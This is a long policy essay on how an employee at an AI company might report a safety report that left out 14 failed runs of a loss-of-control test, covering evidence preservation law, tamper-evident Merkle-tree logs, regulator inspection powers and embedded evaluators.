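> On 3 March the company published a safety report stating that its new model passed a loss-of-control test. The company's records show that it ran this test 50 times between 9 and 11 February and that the model failed 14 times. The published result counts only the other 36 runs. The records are in the evaluation team's log folder for that test, which also contains the name of the saved model. The folder should show whether anyone recorded a reason for excluding the 14 runs. I have not found one, but a software fault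 is possible. I believe the safety report may be materially misleading under SB 53. I have not attached the logs because they contain secret company code and settings. Very few people can open the folder, so I ask that you contact me through my lawyer before mentioning it to the company.

The report includes the published claim, the figures that contradict it, the dates, the location of the evidence and the law the company may have broken. It also includes the most likely innocent explanation, which makes the report more credible and shows the investigator what to check first. It omits the harness code, settings, test tasks, model outputs and checkpoint. It also omits the engineer's name, which the lawyer knows.

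The report names the folder but leaves out its network address and any login details. The Attorney General does not need the checkpoint's exact location on the company's servers, and a thief could use it. The health-privacy rule recognises a similar problem with pointers to sensitive information. If a hospital removes patients' names from its records, a code that lets someone restore them still counts as patient information.

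### Asking an expert before reporting

The engineer may not be ready to send a report. Leaving out faulty runs may be normal, and the colleagues who could confirm this are the ones who left them out. Third Opinion, which OAISIS (2024) launched in December 2024, lets people at AI companies ask outside experts such questions without revealing confidential information. OAISIS, since renamed AIWI, was still offering the service in July 2026.

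AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes how a user can put a question to independent experts. The user submits the question through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and receives login details for checking the replies. AIWI stores no email addresses, so it cannot send notifications. Its staff offer an anonymous call to refine the question, then look for experts. The user can suggest experts and controls who sees the question. Each expert must accept confidentiality terms before receiving it. Answers can take several weeks. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

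Refining the question matters most because it turns a question about one company into a question about a standard. In AIWI's example, an employee first asks whether "my lab" should publish its test results. In the final version, the employee asks under what circumstances AI companies should publish them and what leading companies have done. The engineer could ask when a developer may leave runs out of a published safety test, and what record of the reason it should keep. That question includes no company name, model name or figures. If the experts say a developer should record a reason for each excluded run, the engineer can look for those reasons in the folder.

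An expert who answers a general question cannot tell the engineer whether a software fault spoiled these 14 runs. AIWI also asks users to be as specific as possible while writing nothing that a knowledgeable colleague would recognise, which is difficult in a field as small as loss-of-control testing. It does not guarantee that it will find an expert, that the expert will be right, or that the user will stay anonymous. To reduce the risk of being identified, it advises users to avoid work computers and to disguise their writing style with a language model running on their own machine.

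A court could also force AIWI to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted, according to the service's launch announcement, *Launching Third Opinion*. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, says that even a general request for help in choosing one is not legally privileged, so it could come out in later proceedings. The engineer should therefore keep the details for a lawyer. Under AIWI's current process, anyone who is still worried after hearing from the experts can go on to an organisation whose advice is privileged, and AIWI can introduce the same experts to that organisation where the law allows.

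### The case for taking copies

A serious argument for taking the files anyway is that busy officials may ignore a report with little detail, and an employee who leaves the evidence behind may be unable to prove retaliation later.

Officials have many reports to review. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 fiscal year, including roughly 12,000 from two people. Whistleblowers also worry that nobody will act on their reports. This doubt was one of three common deterrents in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which examined well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. Each deterrent appeared in 40% to 80% of the cases.

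This is a good argument against sending only a plain statement, but a weaker one against sending a pointer, which gives a busy official something quick to check. The SEC's praise for the whistleblower who identified documents and HHS's account of what makes a subpoena enforceable both suggest that specific information helps a case move forward. Neither shows how often a detailed tip succeeds where a vague one fails. Beri and Baker's cases can't show this either, because they include only whistleblowers who succeeded. Beri and Baker recommend giving an AI whistleblower office enough staff to sort its tips, since even a precise pointer could otherwise go unread.

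A pointer is also useful only to someone who can obtain the records, which a journalist usually cannot. Some dangers are also hard to describe without showing them. HHS accepted that whistleblowers can often make their case without identifying patients, but said this is not always possible, especially in cases about care and billing. An employee of an AI company might face the same difficulty if a model had produced workable instructions for a weapon. An expert might need to read part of the output to judge it, but sending that excerpt would itself be dangerous.

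In Beri and Baker's sample of famous cases, 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Those cases may not be typical, but anyone preparing a report should plan for the possibility.

Test logs would not help an engineer much in proving retaliation. In the EU, if an employee shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves it had good grounds for what it did. Under the Directive's preamble, authorities should supply proof that an external report took place, so a receipt from the AI Office could help the engineer more than a copy of the logs. SB 53 has no such presumption at the start, so an engineer in California has more need for a private, dated note of the report and what followed.

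The objection is partly right. The messages and performance reviews that might reveal a manager's motive are on the company's systems, and an employee usually loses access to them on the day of dismissal. A lawyer can demand them during a lawsuit, but legal processes are slow. Wilson and colleagues report that the official investigation of a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, took nearly four years. Employees therefore have a much stronger reason to copy their own performance reviews than to copy test logs, and the reviews contain few AI secrets. An American employee should still ask a lawyer first, since company policy may forbid copying even the reviews.

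An anonymous whistleblower has no receipt in their own name, though the login to an anonymous inbox may later help prove who wrote the report. Third Opinion's deletion rule protects users from a court order but also destroys evidence that they took advice and acted carefully. If the company later disputes what the logs contained, the engineer's note will be weak evidence on its own. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, could help show whether the logs have changed.

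### When redactions and pointers give too much away

Redaction often fails for simple reasons. A black box drawn over text in a PDF may leave the words underneath, where anyone can copy them. The file may also record who edited it and when. Even a properly redacted log page may show how long each run took or which tools the model used, which a rival might learn from.

Typing the necessary facts into a new document is safer than blacking out parts of the original, because the new document carries none of the original's hidden text or printing marks. It is weaker proof, but at this stage its purpose is to help the recipient decide whether to demand the original.

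Pointers are more likely to expose the whistleblower than to reveal the company's secrets. If an official names the engineer's folder in a letter to the company, the company's access records may show which of the six people opened it recently. The EU's confidentiality duty covers any information from which someone could directly or indirectly deduce the whistleblower's identity, and the folder's name would seem to qualify. An authority may disclose such information when an investigation or court case requires it, but must normally warn the whistleblower first. SB 53 places no comparable duty on the Attorney General.

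An official can reduce the danger by asking for slightly more than the pointer describes. The Attorney General could request the complete records of every test mentioned in the company's published safety report, without naming the folder. That request includes the 50 runs and is still specific enough to justify to a court. Anyone who had read the public report could have prompted it. The company might still guess who the source was, particularly if the letter arrived a week after the engineer had asked a manager about the missing runs.

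## What stops a company from destroying evidence left in place?

The engineer's report identifies the folder the Attorney General should ask for, but that doesn't help if the company empties the folder first. A preservation duty is a legal duty to keep records unaltered. In the United States, it usually begins when somebody expects an investigation or a lawsuit, which may be months after the test. AI laws add rules that apply from the start. Those rules mostly cover summaries and published documents, so a company can often delete the raw log of a safety test without breaking them.

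### The crime of destroying records

The federal offence that fits best is in section 1519 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which applies to anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record in order to obstruct a matter within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have started, because the section also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" one. A manager who deletes the 14 failed runs because a federal inquiry seems likely could commit the crime before any official has heard of the test.

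The Ninth Circuit's *Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, lists what prosecutors must prove. Obstruction must be a substantial purpose of the defendant's but need not be the only or main one, so a manager who also wanted to free up storage could still be guilty. The defendant need not know that the matter is federal. But the destruction or concealment has to succeed. The court upheld the acquittal of a man who meant to delete emails, because prosecutors could not prove he had deleted them, and moving emails to a "deleted items" folder did not count as concealing them.

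A test log is plainly a record. A checkpoint is less obviously one, but the section also covers physical objects that people use to record or preserve information, such as storage drives.

The engineer's bigger problem is that the report went to a state official. If the company deleted the logs only to defeat a Californian inquiry, section 1519 would probably not apply, because federal jurisdiction is not established, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Prosecutors would also need a federal matter, such as an SEC inquiry into whether the company misled investors about the model. Destroying evidence is a crime under California law too, but only a misdemeanour.

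Section 1519 also applies to whistleblowers. An employee who copied files, then panicked and deleted them to keep them from federal investigators, could be committing the same crime as the manager.

### The duty to keep documents for a lawsuit

Courts have long required people to keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Company lawyers usually then issue a "litigation hold", an instruction to staff to stop deleting certain records and switch off any software that deletes them automatically.

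Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal court can do when a party loses electronic records. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) notes that the rule keeps the existing duty to preserve records rather than creating a new one. Before imposing a sanction, the court must find that the party should have kept the records because it anticipated litigation, that it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and that nobody can restore or replace them.

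The sanction then depends on harm and intent. According to *FRCP 37 discovery sanctions*, a court that finds that the loss harmed the other side can order measures to cure that harm. If it finds that the company intended to deprive the other side of the records, it can presume the records were unfavourable to the company, tell the jury to do the same, or end the case in the other side's favour.

*Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature, explains that several federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, used to let juries draw an unfavourable conclusion about a party that had destroyed evidence through negligence alone. The 2015 amendment ended that for electronic records.

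Suppose the company's servers delete test logs after 90 days. If the logs disappear before the company has reason to expect a lawsuit, it has broken no duty. If the engineer has already complained in writing and nobody switches off the deletion, a court could order the company to make up for the harm. The severe sanctions require proof that somebody wanted the logs gone. The company might also argue that investigators can replace the logs by rerunning the test on the checkpoint. A rerun would show how the model behaves, but not why staff discarded 14 runs.

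A confidential report to the Attorney General does not trigger the company's duty to preserve evidence, because the company doesn't know about it. An internal report might, because once an employee has told the compliance team in writing that a published safety report may break SB 53, the company has reason to expect legal trouble. Deleting evidence after that is much harder to excuse. This is an advantage of reporting internally, even anonymously, but an internal report also warns anyone who wants to delete the logs.

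### What AI laws require developers to keep

The EU has the most detailed rules. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and what they found. Providers can comply by following the Act's voluntary code of practice, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

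According to the text of that chapter at artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the code must keep detailed descriptions of their safety tests and the results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. They must also be able to show the AI Office their key decisions about risk, though the code sets no separate period for this and does not mention internal messages. The transparency chapter adds a Model Documentation Form, which AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as a simple way to record what the Act requires.

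A description of a test is much less useful than its log, because the person who left out the failed results may also write the description. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) partly addresses this by giving the regulator some raw material. A company's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, plus any other record of the model's behaviour that matters to understanding a risk. The Office can ask for more samples. It normally receives the unredacted report by the time the model goes on the market, and the company cannot delete the Office's copy.

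If the company picked five of the 50 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the 14 failures would be about 82%. If it picked twenty, it would miss every failure only about once in 6,400 tries. But a company that had already discarded the failures would probably pick from the other 36 runs, and even checking all 36 would not reveal the problem.

The code requires companies to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. It therefore allows deletion, and it does not require companies to keep checkpoints.

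SB 53 requires much less. A developer that redacts a document it must publish under the act has to keep the unredacted information for five years, according to AGORA's text of the act. The engineer's company left the 14 failures out of the report rather than redacting them, so this rule doesn't require it to keep records of them.

New York adopted a much stronger rule and then repealed it. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required large developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing. They had to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The governor signed an amendment in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement text, the New York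 State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same five-year rule for redactions as California but no rule on test records.

| Rule | What the developer keeps | For how long | Raw test logs? | Internal messages? | Checkpoints? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, test records | Detailed descriptions of tests and results | 10 years after the model goes on the market | Only samples, sent to the AI Office | No | No |
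| EU code, incident records | Relevant information about serious incidents | 5 years | If relevant to an incident | If relevant to an incident | No |
| SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text (repealed) | Tests and results, in enough detail to repeat the testing | Deployment plus 5 years | In part | No | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | No | No | No |

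The penalties are also uneven. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's amended act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but failing to keep records is not on its list of punishable violations.

That list includes a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework, and SB 53 has a similar rule. A company that promised in its framework to keep every safety-test log for five years would therefore break the law if it deleted one early.

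### Logs that show tampering

Even under a strict retention rule, the company controls the records, and an investigator may not be able to tell whether someone has edited them. Hashes, short codes that change whenever a file does, can help investigators detect edits without revealing secrets. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a 32-byte code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code.

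A company could protect its test logs like this:

1. Software hashes each log entry as it writes it. An entry might be the start of a run, a command from the model or the final result.
2. At the end of the day, the software puts the hashes in order, joins them in pairs and hashes each pair. A million hashes become half a million.
3. It repeats this until one hash is left, called the top hash. The whole structure is a Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle.
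4. The company sends the top hash to an outsider, such as an auditor or regulator, who records when it arrived.

If an investigator later asks for the result of one run, the company supplies that entry and the hash that the software paired with it at each level of the tree. The investigator hashes the entry, joins that hash to the first one supplied, hashes the pair, and repeats the process to the top. If the final hash matches the top hash that the outsider received in February, the entry was in the log that day and nobody has changed it since.

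Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it, so a tree with 20 levels can hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries. Proving that one entry is in a tree of a million therefore takes about 20 partner hashes, or 640 bytes. Proofs for the results of all 50 runs would take at most 32,000 bytes, and the investigator would not have to read any other entry. Web browsers already rely on public logs with this structure to help catch fraudulent website certificates.

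Investigators can also use the tree to detect deletions. If they suspect a gap, they can ask for all of the day's hashes and rebuild the tree. If the company deleted an entry but kept its hash, the hash will have no matching entry. If it deleted both, the top hash will be wrong. The tree cannot restore the entry, so the company still needs backups. But if the missing entries are exactly the disputed results, that could help persuade a court that somebody removed them on purpose.

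An entry with a valid proof can still be false. If an employee records a failure as a pass, the tree will preserve the false result. Someone could also change an entry before that day's top hash is published, or run the test on a machine that the system does not log. Companies can make selective logging harder by recording the start of each run before anyone knows its result. If the log then showed 50 starts but only 36 results, the company would have to explain the other 14 runs.

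### When a hash gives too much away

The engineer could include a hash of the log in the report so that investigators can later check that the company has given them the same file. This can be risky, because anyone who can guess the file's contents can hash the guess and see whether it matches.

Short files are easy to guess. A file that says only "14 failures in 50 runs" has about 500,000 possible versions for tests of up to 1,000 runs, and a laptop can try them all in about a second. A long log full of model output is far too unpredictable to guess this way.

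The hash of a long file can still identify the whistleblower. Some organisations give each reader a slightly different copy, perhaps with an extra space or a changed word. If an official showed the engineer's hash to the company, the company could hash each copy to find the match. The hash of a log that is still growing also reveals when somebody opened it, because a hash taken at 4 p.m. matches only the 4 p.m. version.

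The usual remedy is to add a long, secret random number to the file before hashing it. The engineer could give the hash to the Attorney General and the random number to a lawyer. Once investigators had the log from the company, the lawyer would give them the number so they could recompute the hash. The company would never see the number, so it could not test its copies against the hash.

Merkle trees need the same protection, because the first partner hash in a proof comes from a neighbouring entry. If that entry contains only "run 18: fail", an outsider could guess it from the hash. The software should add a different random number to every entry, and the company must keep those numbers with the log.

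Running a hashing program on a work computer may also leave a trace. If the company already sends out daily top hashes, the engineer can give investigators the dates of the test and let them check.

### How a preservation order warns the company

An official who receives a good description of where the evidence is will want to order the company to keep it. The company will learn from the order that someone has probably reported it, even if the order doesn't name the engineer's folder. The company's lawyers must then pass the order to whoever controls the folder, who may be the person who left out the failures.

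The order does make deletion riskier. Nobody who has read it can plausibly claim later that the logs were deleted as part of routine housekeeping, and most company lawyers would insist on obeying it. So a targeted order probably protects the evidence quite well, though it protects the whistleblower poorly.

Waiting can be worse for the evidence. The engineer's test ended on 11 February, so a 90-day deletion schedule would remove the last logs on 12 May. The EU AI Office normally has up to three months to report on follow-up. If the engineer reported on 16 March and the Office took the full three months, the logs would have been gone for about five weeks when it responded.

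An official could hide the source by sending the same order to every large developer after each major release, covering all the tests in that developer's published safety report. Because the order would follow every major release, it wouldn't reveal that anyone had complained. But companies would know it was coming, so a dishonest one could delete its records of failed tests before the release.

Many AI developers rent their servers, so another option is to go to the company that owns them. Under the Stored Communications Act, a US government body can require a cloud provider to preserve the records it already holds while the government seeks a court order or other legal demand. The requirement lasts 90 days and can be renewed once. The Act does not require the provider to tell its customer, although the contract between them might. This won't work if the developer owns its data centre. Some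 cloud providers are also large investors in the developers they host.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), from July 2026, addresses part of the problem. Officials evaluating a model can require the provider to switch off any logging of their access, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. The provider knows that an evaluation is under way but cannot see which behaviour the officials are testing. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if the evidence suggests a breach at first sight. The article on interim measures gives blocking a model's release as an example but does not mention preserving records.

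### Routine retention and targeted orders

A routine retention rule preserves evidence without alerting the company to a report. If every developer has to keep every safety-test log for five years, the logs are still there when the report arrives. The rule also protects evidence of problems that nobody has noticed yet.

The objections to routine retention are strongest for material other than test logs. Every stored checkpoint is another set of weights to guard, although storage is fairly cheap. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Keeping all internal messages for years would expose many private conversations, and staff might start discussing safety problems only in person. An employer could also search old messages and access records to identify a whistleblower.

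It would be sensible for companies to routinely keep all safety-test logs, send the daily top hashes to an outsider, and keep only those checkpoints whose results they have published. Officials could use targeted orders for messages, ideally after securing the logs and warning the whistleblower. New York's repealed text would be a good starting point for the routine record-keeping, but it required developers to record their tests only "as and when reasonably possible". That wording would need to change, because a company that had dropped 14 failures could have tried to use it as an excuse.

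## How can a regulator inspect evidence on company premises?

In an on-site inspection, an official follows a pointer to the evidence and reads it there, so the harness code and the checkpoint never leave the company's machines. This works only if the official has a legal right to look. American nuclear inspectors have had that right for decades, but most of the officials who might receive the engineer's report about the 14 dropped failures lack it.

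### From a tip to a finding

The official first decides whether the report justifies an inspection. The claim has to be specific enough to check and has to matter if it is true. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 mentions an anonymous complaint from the Quad Cities power station in Illinois that the agency could not evaluate because it was too vague. The engineer's report gives a test, dates and a count, so it would probably pass.

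An American inspector usually needs a warrant to enter a company's premises without its consent. The Supreme Court decided this in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety, though later cases exempt some closely regulated industries. The standard for the warrant is lower than in a criminal case. The agency can show either specific evidence of a violation or that it chose the company under a neutral inspection plan.

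The agency then picks its inspectors. At least one must be able to read a test log and notice what is missing. The inspectors should not know the whistleblower's name, so that they cannot reveal it by accident.

Advance notice lets a company have the right staff ready, but it also gives the company time to hide or destroy evidence. Surprise matters more for digital records than for most physical evidence because someone can delete a folder in seconds. A regulator could compromise by giving notice of the visit but requiring the company to disable all deletion as soon as the notice arrives.

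The inspectors would ask for a list of every run that started between 9 and 11 February, the result of each, and any note explaining an exclusion. A company employee could open the logs while the inspectors watched. If the notes did not answer their questions, the inspectors could ask for a rerun on the checkpoint. They would leave with their own notes and perhaps a hash of the log, but not a copy of the log.

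Finally, they write down whether the failures were real and wrongly dropped, a software fault explains them, or the records are not enough to tell. Only the first finding would justify a penalty, but the last might justify a second visit.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office three main powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model when the documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and can request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to fix a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the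 model.

The Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, although providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A provider that refuses access, or gives incomplete or misleading information, faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main rules. The Act covers American companies that offer their models in the EU, so the Office could write to the engineer's employer in California and ask for the results of all 50 runs.

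These three articles do not mention entering a building. The EU's Digital Services Act expressly lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms. The AI Act does give the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over products that a company builds on its own model, and those powers can include unannounced visits. It is unclear whether they would extend to the test logs of the underlying model. It is also unclear whether "access to the model" includes a checkpoint saved months before release, and the engineer's case may depend on this.

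The Office therefore depends on the company to send the right records, which is a weakness when the complaint is that the company left some out. The threat of a fine helps. A daily top hash held by an outsider would also help, because it could show that the company's answer was incomplete.

### California and the federal government

California's regulator has fewer powers. SB 53 does not give the state's Office of Emergency Services a right to inspect, and the Institute for Law & AI finds that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send it quarterly summaries of their risk assessments.

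Whistleblowers' reports go to the Attorney General instead, so the official who hears about the dropped failures is not the one who reads the company's risk summaries. The Institute for Law & AI urges the two offices to work together and hire technical experts. The Attorney General can subpoena records under a general power in California's Government Code. That should be enough to obtain the logs if the safety report was misleading, but perhaps not if the company broke no law.

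Federal arrangements are mostly voluntary. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President) provides for classified benchmarks for AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that month that the order should make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

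Even a mandatory test might have little effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework under which the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate a model before its release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing.

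### How nuclear inspectors handle tips

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's nuclear plants and can fine them or shut them down. It calls a tip an "allegation", meaning an unconfirmed claim of wrongdoing or inadequacy. An NRC review board decides how to handle each one. It can send inspectors, pass the matter to investigators who work much as criminal investigators do, or ask the plant's owner to look into it and reply.

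Each allegation usually contains one to three separate concerns, and the NRC checks them individually.

| Year | Allegations received | Reactor concerns substantiated | Concerns substantiated at other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 268 | 26% | 56% |
| 2024 | 261 | 18% | 39%, with some still open |
| 2020–2024 | 170 to 270 a year | about 22% on average | about 47% on average |

The other sites include fuel plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material. The NRC fails to confirm roughly four in five reactor concerns. Some of these were mistaken rather than invented, and others were probably true but impossible to prove. An AI regulator should expect similar results, so it needs a way to check tips that does little damage when a tip is wrong.

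The NRC compares the number of reports from workers at each site with the median, which was three in 2024, and looks more closely at sites far above it. Reports from the Saint Lucie plant in Florida rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. A team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection and found that they felt free to raise concerns. A specialist then interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found a problem that the first interviews had missed. Senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their bosses. The NRC returned in December 2024 and March 2025 to check on efforts to fix this, and the March inspection found no new problems.

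The programme has been less useful to workers who say they suffered for speaking up. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the discrimination concerns from 2024, though most of those that warranted an investigation were still open.

Since the late 1970s, the NRC has also stationed resident inspectors at power plants, normally at least two to a plant. They work for the government but have an office on the site. Federal regulations require the owner to give them the same immediate access as a regular employee, subject to the usual security and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC has traditionally limited how long an inspector can stay at one plant, to keep inspectors from getting too close to the people they inspect.

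A resident inspector can read a control room logbook without anyone asking why, because the inspector does this every day. No AI regulator has a resident inspector.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Nuclear inspectors can see almost everything. Chemical weapons inspections were harder to negotiate because the inspectors might come from a rival country and the site might hold unrelated military or commercial secrets. The negotiators agreed on "managed access", which lets the host hide things if it finds another way to answer the inspectors' question.

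The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The requesting state names the site and explains its suspicion. The organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority.
2. The host state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.
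3. The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and the inspectors can check the exits once they arrive.
4. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see. They must get inside within 108 hours of entering the country, and can then stay for up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to more.
5. The inspectors report the facts they found, and also how much access and cooperation they got.

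During the negotiation, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let only one inspector into a room. It can limit chemical analysis to whether a banned substance is present, so that the inspectors learn nothing about the plant's other products. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of entering them all. But if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

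Most of this would work well for a test log. The company could cover the harness code and settings and show only the start time, the model's actions and the result of each run. If the inspectors suspected that the hidden code had caused the failures, the company could let one of them read it on a company screen. Random selection also works, provided the inspectors pick the runs themselves from a complete list of the runs that were started.

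A wait of four and a half days would be too long for digital evidence, because files can be deleted quickly. Instead of recording vehicles at the gate, inspectors would have to rely on a freeze on deletion and a log of every file that leaves the system.

There is also little evidence of how well managed access works against a determined cheat. States have tested it in practice inspections, including at British military sites, but no state requested a real challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Requesting one means publicly accusing another government, so states have more reason to hesitate than an AI regulator inspecting a company under its own law.

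### How to inspect without revealing the tip

A company that learns why the inspectors came will start looking for the person who told them. The simplest precaution is to ask about the concern during a visit that would have happened anyway. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regularly inspects how well plants find and fix their own problems, and its inspectors use those visits to ask whether staff feel able to raise concerns. At the Quad Cities plant, where reports rose from 3 to 11 in a year, they spoke to 179 people, which would make it hard to guess who had complained.

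Suppose the engineer's company ran 20 tests for its safety report, and a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has reported the loss-of-control test. Inspectors arrive on what looks like a routine visit. How suspicious the manager should become depends on how much they ask for:

- If they ask only for the loss-of-control test, the manager should now put the chance of a tip at about 69%, since a random choice would have landed on that test only one time in 20.
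- If they ask for five tests including that one, the chance is about 31%.
- If they ask for all 20, it stays at 10%, because they would have done the same without a tip.

Asking for everything hides the tip completely but takes the most work. Asking for five tests may be a sensible compromise for a small agency, if it has picked five at random on earlier visits to other companies. If it has always asked for one, a request for five will look odd.

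Interviews need the same care. If inspectors speak only to the six people with access to the folder, they reveal that they already know about it. They could instead interview the whole evaluation team, ask everyone the same questions, and spend no more time with the engineer than with anyone else. The engineer has to be ready to answer without lying or revealing that they knew about the inspection beforehand.

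The law affects whether a regulator can seek evidence without revealing a tip. An American agency with a neutral inspection plan can obtain a warrant without mentioning one. An agency without such a plan may have to describe its specific evidence to a judge, and the company might later see the warrant application. In the EU, the AI Office must state the purpose of a request for information. It could truthfully say that it is checking whether the provider's published test results are complete.

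None of this helps much in a very small group. The NRC does not publish allegation figures for most of the small sites it regulates, because an employer with few staff can more easily work out who complained. The engineer is one of six, and would be at risk even if the inspectors did everything right.

### Evaluators stationed inside AI companies

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a form of resident inspection for the AI industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

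Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical case for evaluators working inside the company. Outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company uses the model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deception and is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, argues that final testing could not have caught the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems. Similarly, in the engineer's case, someone testing the released model would never see that the company had dropped 14 runs in February.

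Anthropic committed to the plan immediately. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, while Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without making a similar commitment, according to Lau and colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks.

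On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to introduce internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Lau and colleagues also list dedicated oversight teams. The accord is voluntary, though it leaves open the possibility that the steps might later become law, and Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor who visits to check the controls has much less access than an evaluator with a desk and a login, and none of these accounts mentions a promise of employee-like access.

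In November, Amodei (2026) proposed making the idea law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Embedded evaluators are one of its five principles, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the general pace of progress. The proposal, as described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), would require every frontier company to let evaluators examine its safety practices and risk controls. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents, with the most sensitive information going only to evaluators or regulators. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable, but only through a defined administrative process.

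The voluntary version lacks that last power. An evaluator who found the 14 failures today could tell the company and perhaps the public, but could not stop the release.

### Objections about cost, capture and access

Inspection is expensive. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* describes a basic inspection programme that takes thousands of hours for each of the 95 reactors. Mitch and colleagues compared ways to enforce security rules at AI companies, and expected a government regime with in-person inspections to provide the most security but also burden the industry most. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and that evaluation has no settled funding system.

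But there are few companies to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. Six evaluators at each would be 30 people, who would cost $15 million a year even at $500,000 each. That is trivial for companies of this size. Running tests would add computing costs, perhaps large ones, but reading logs takes very little computing power.

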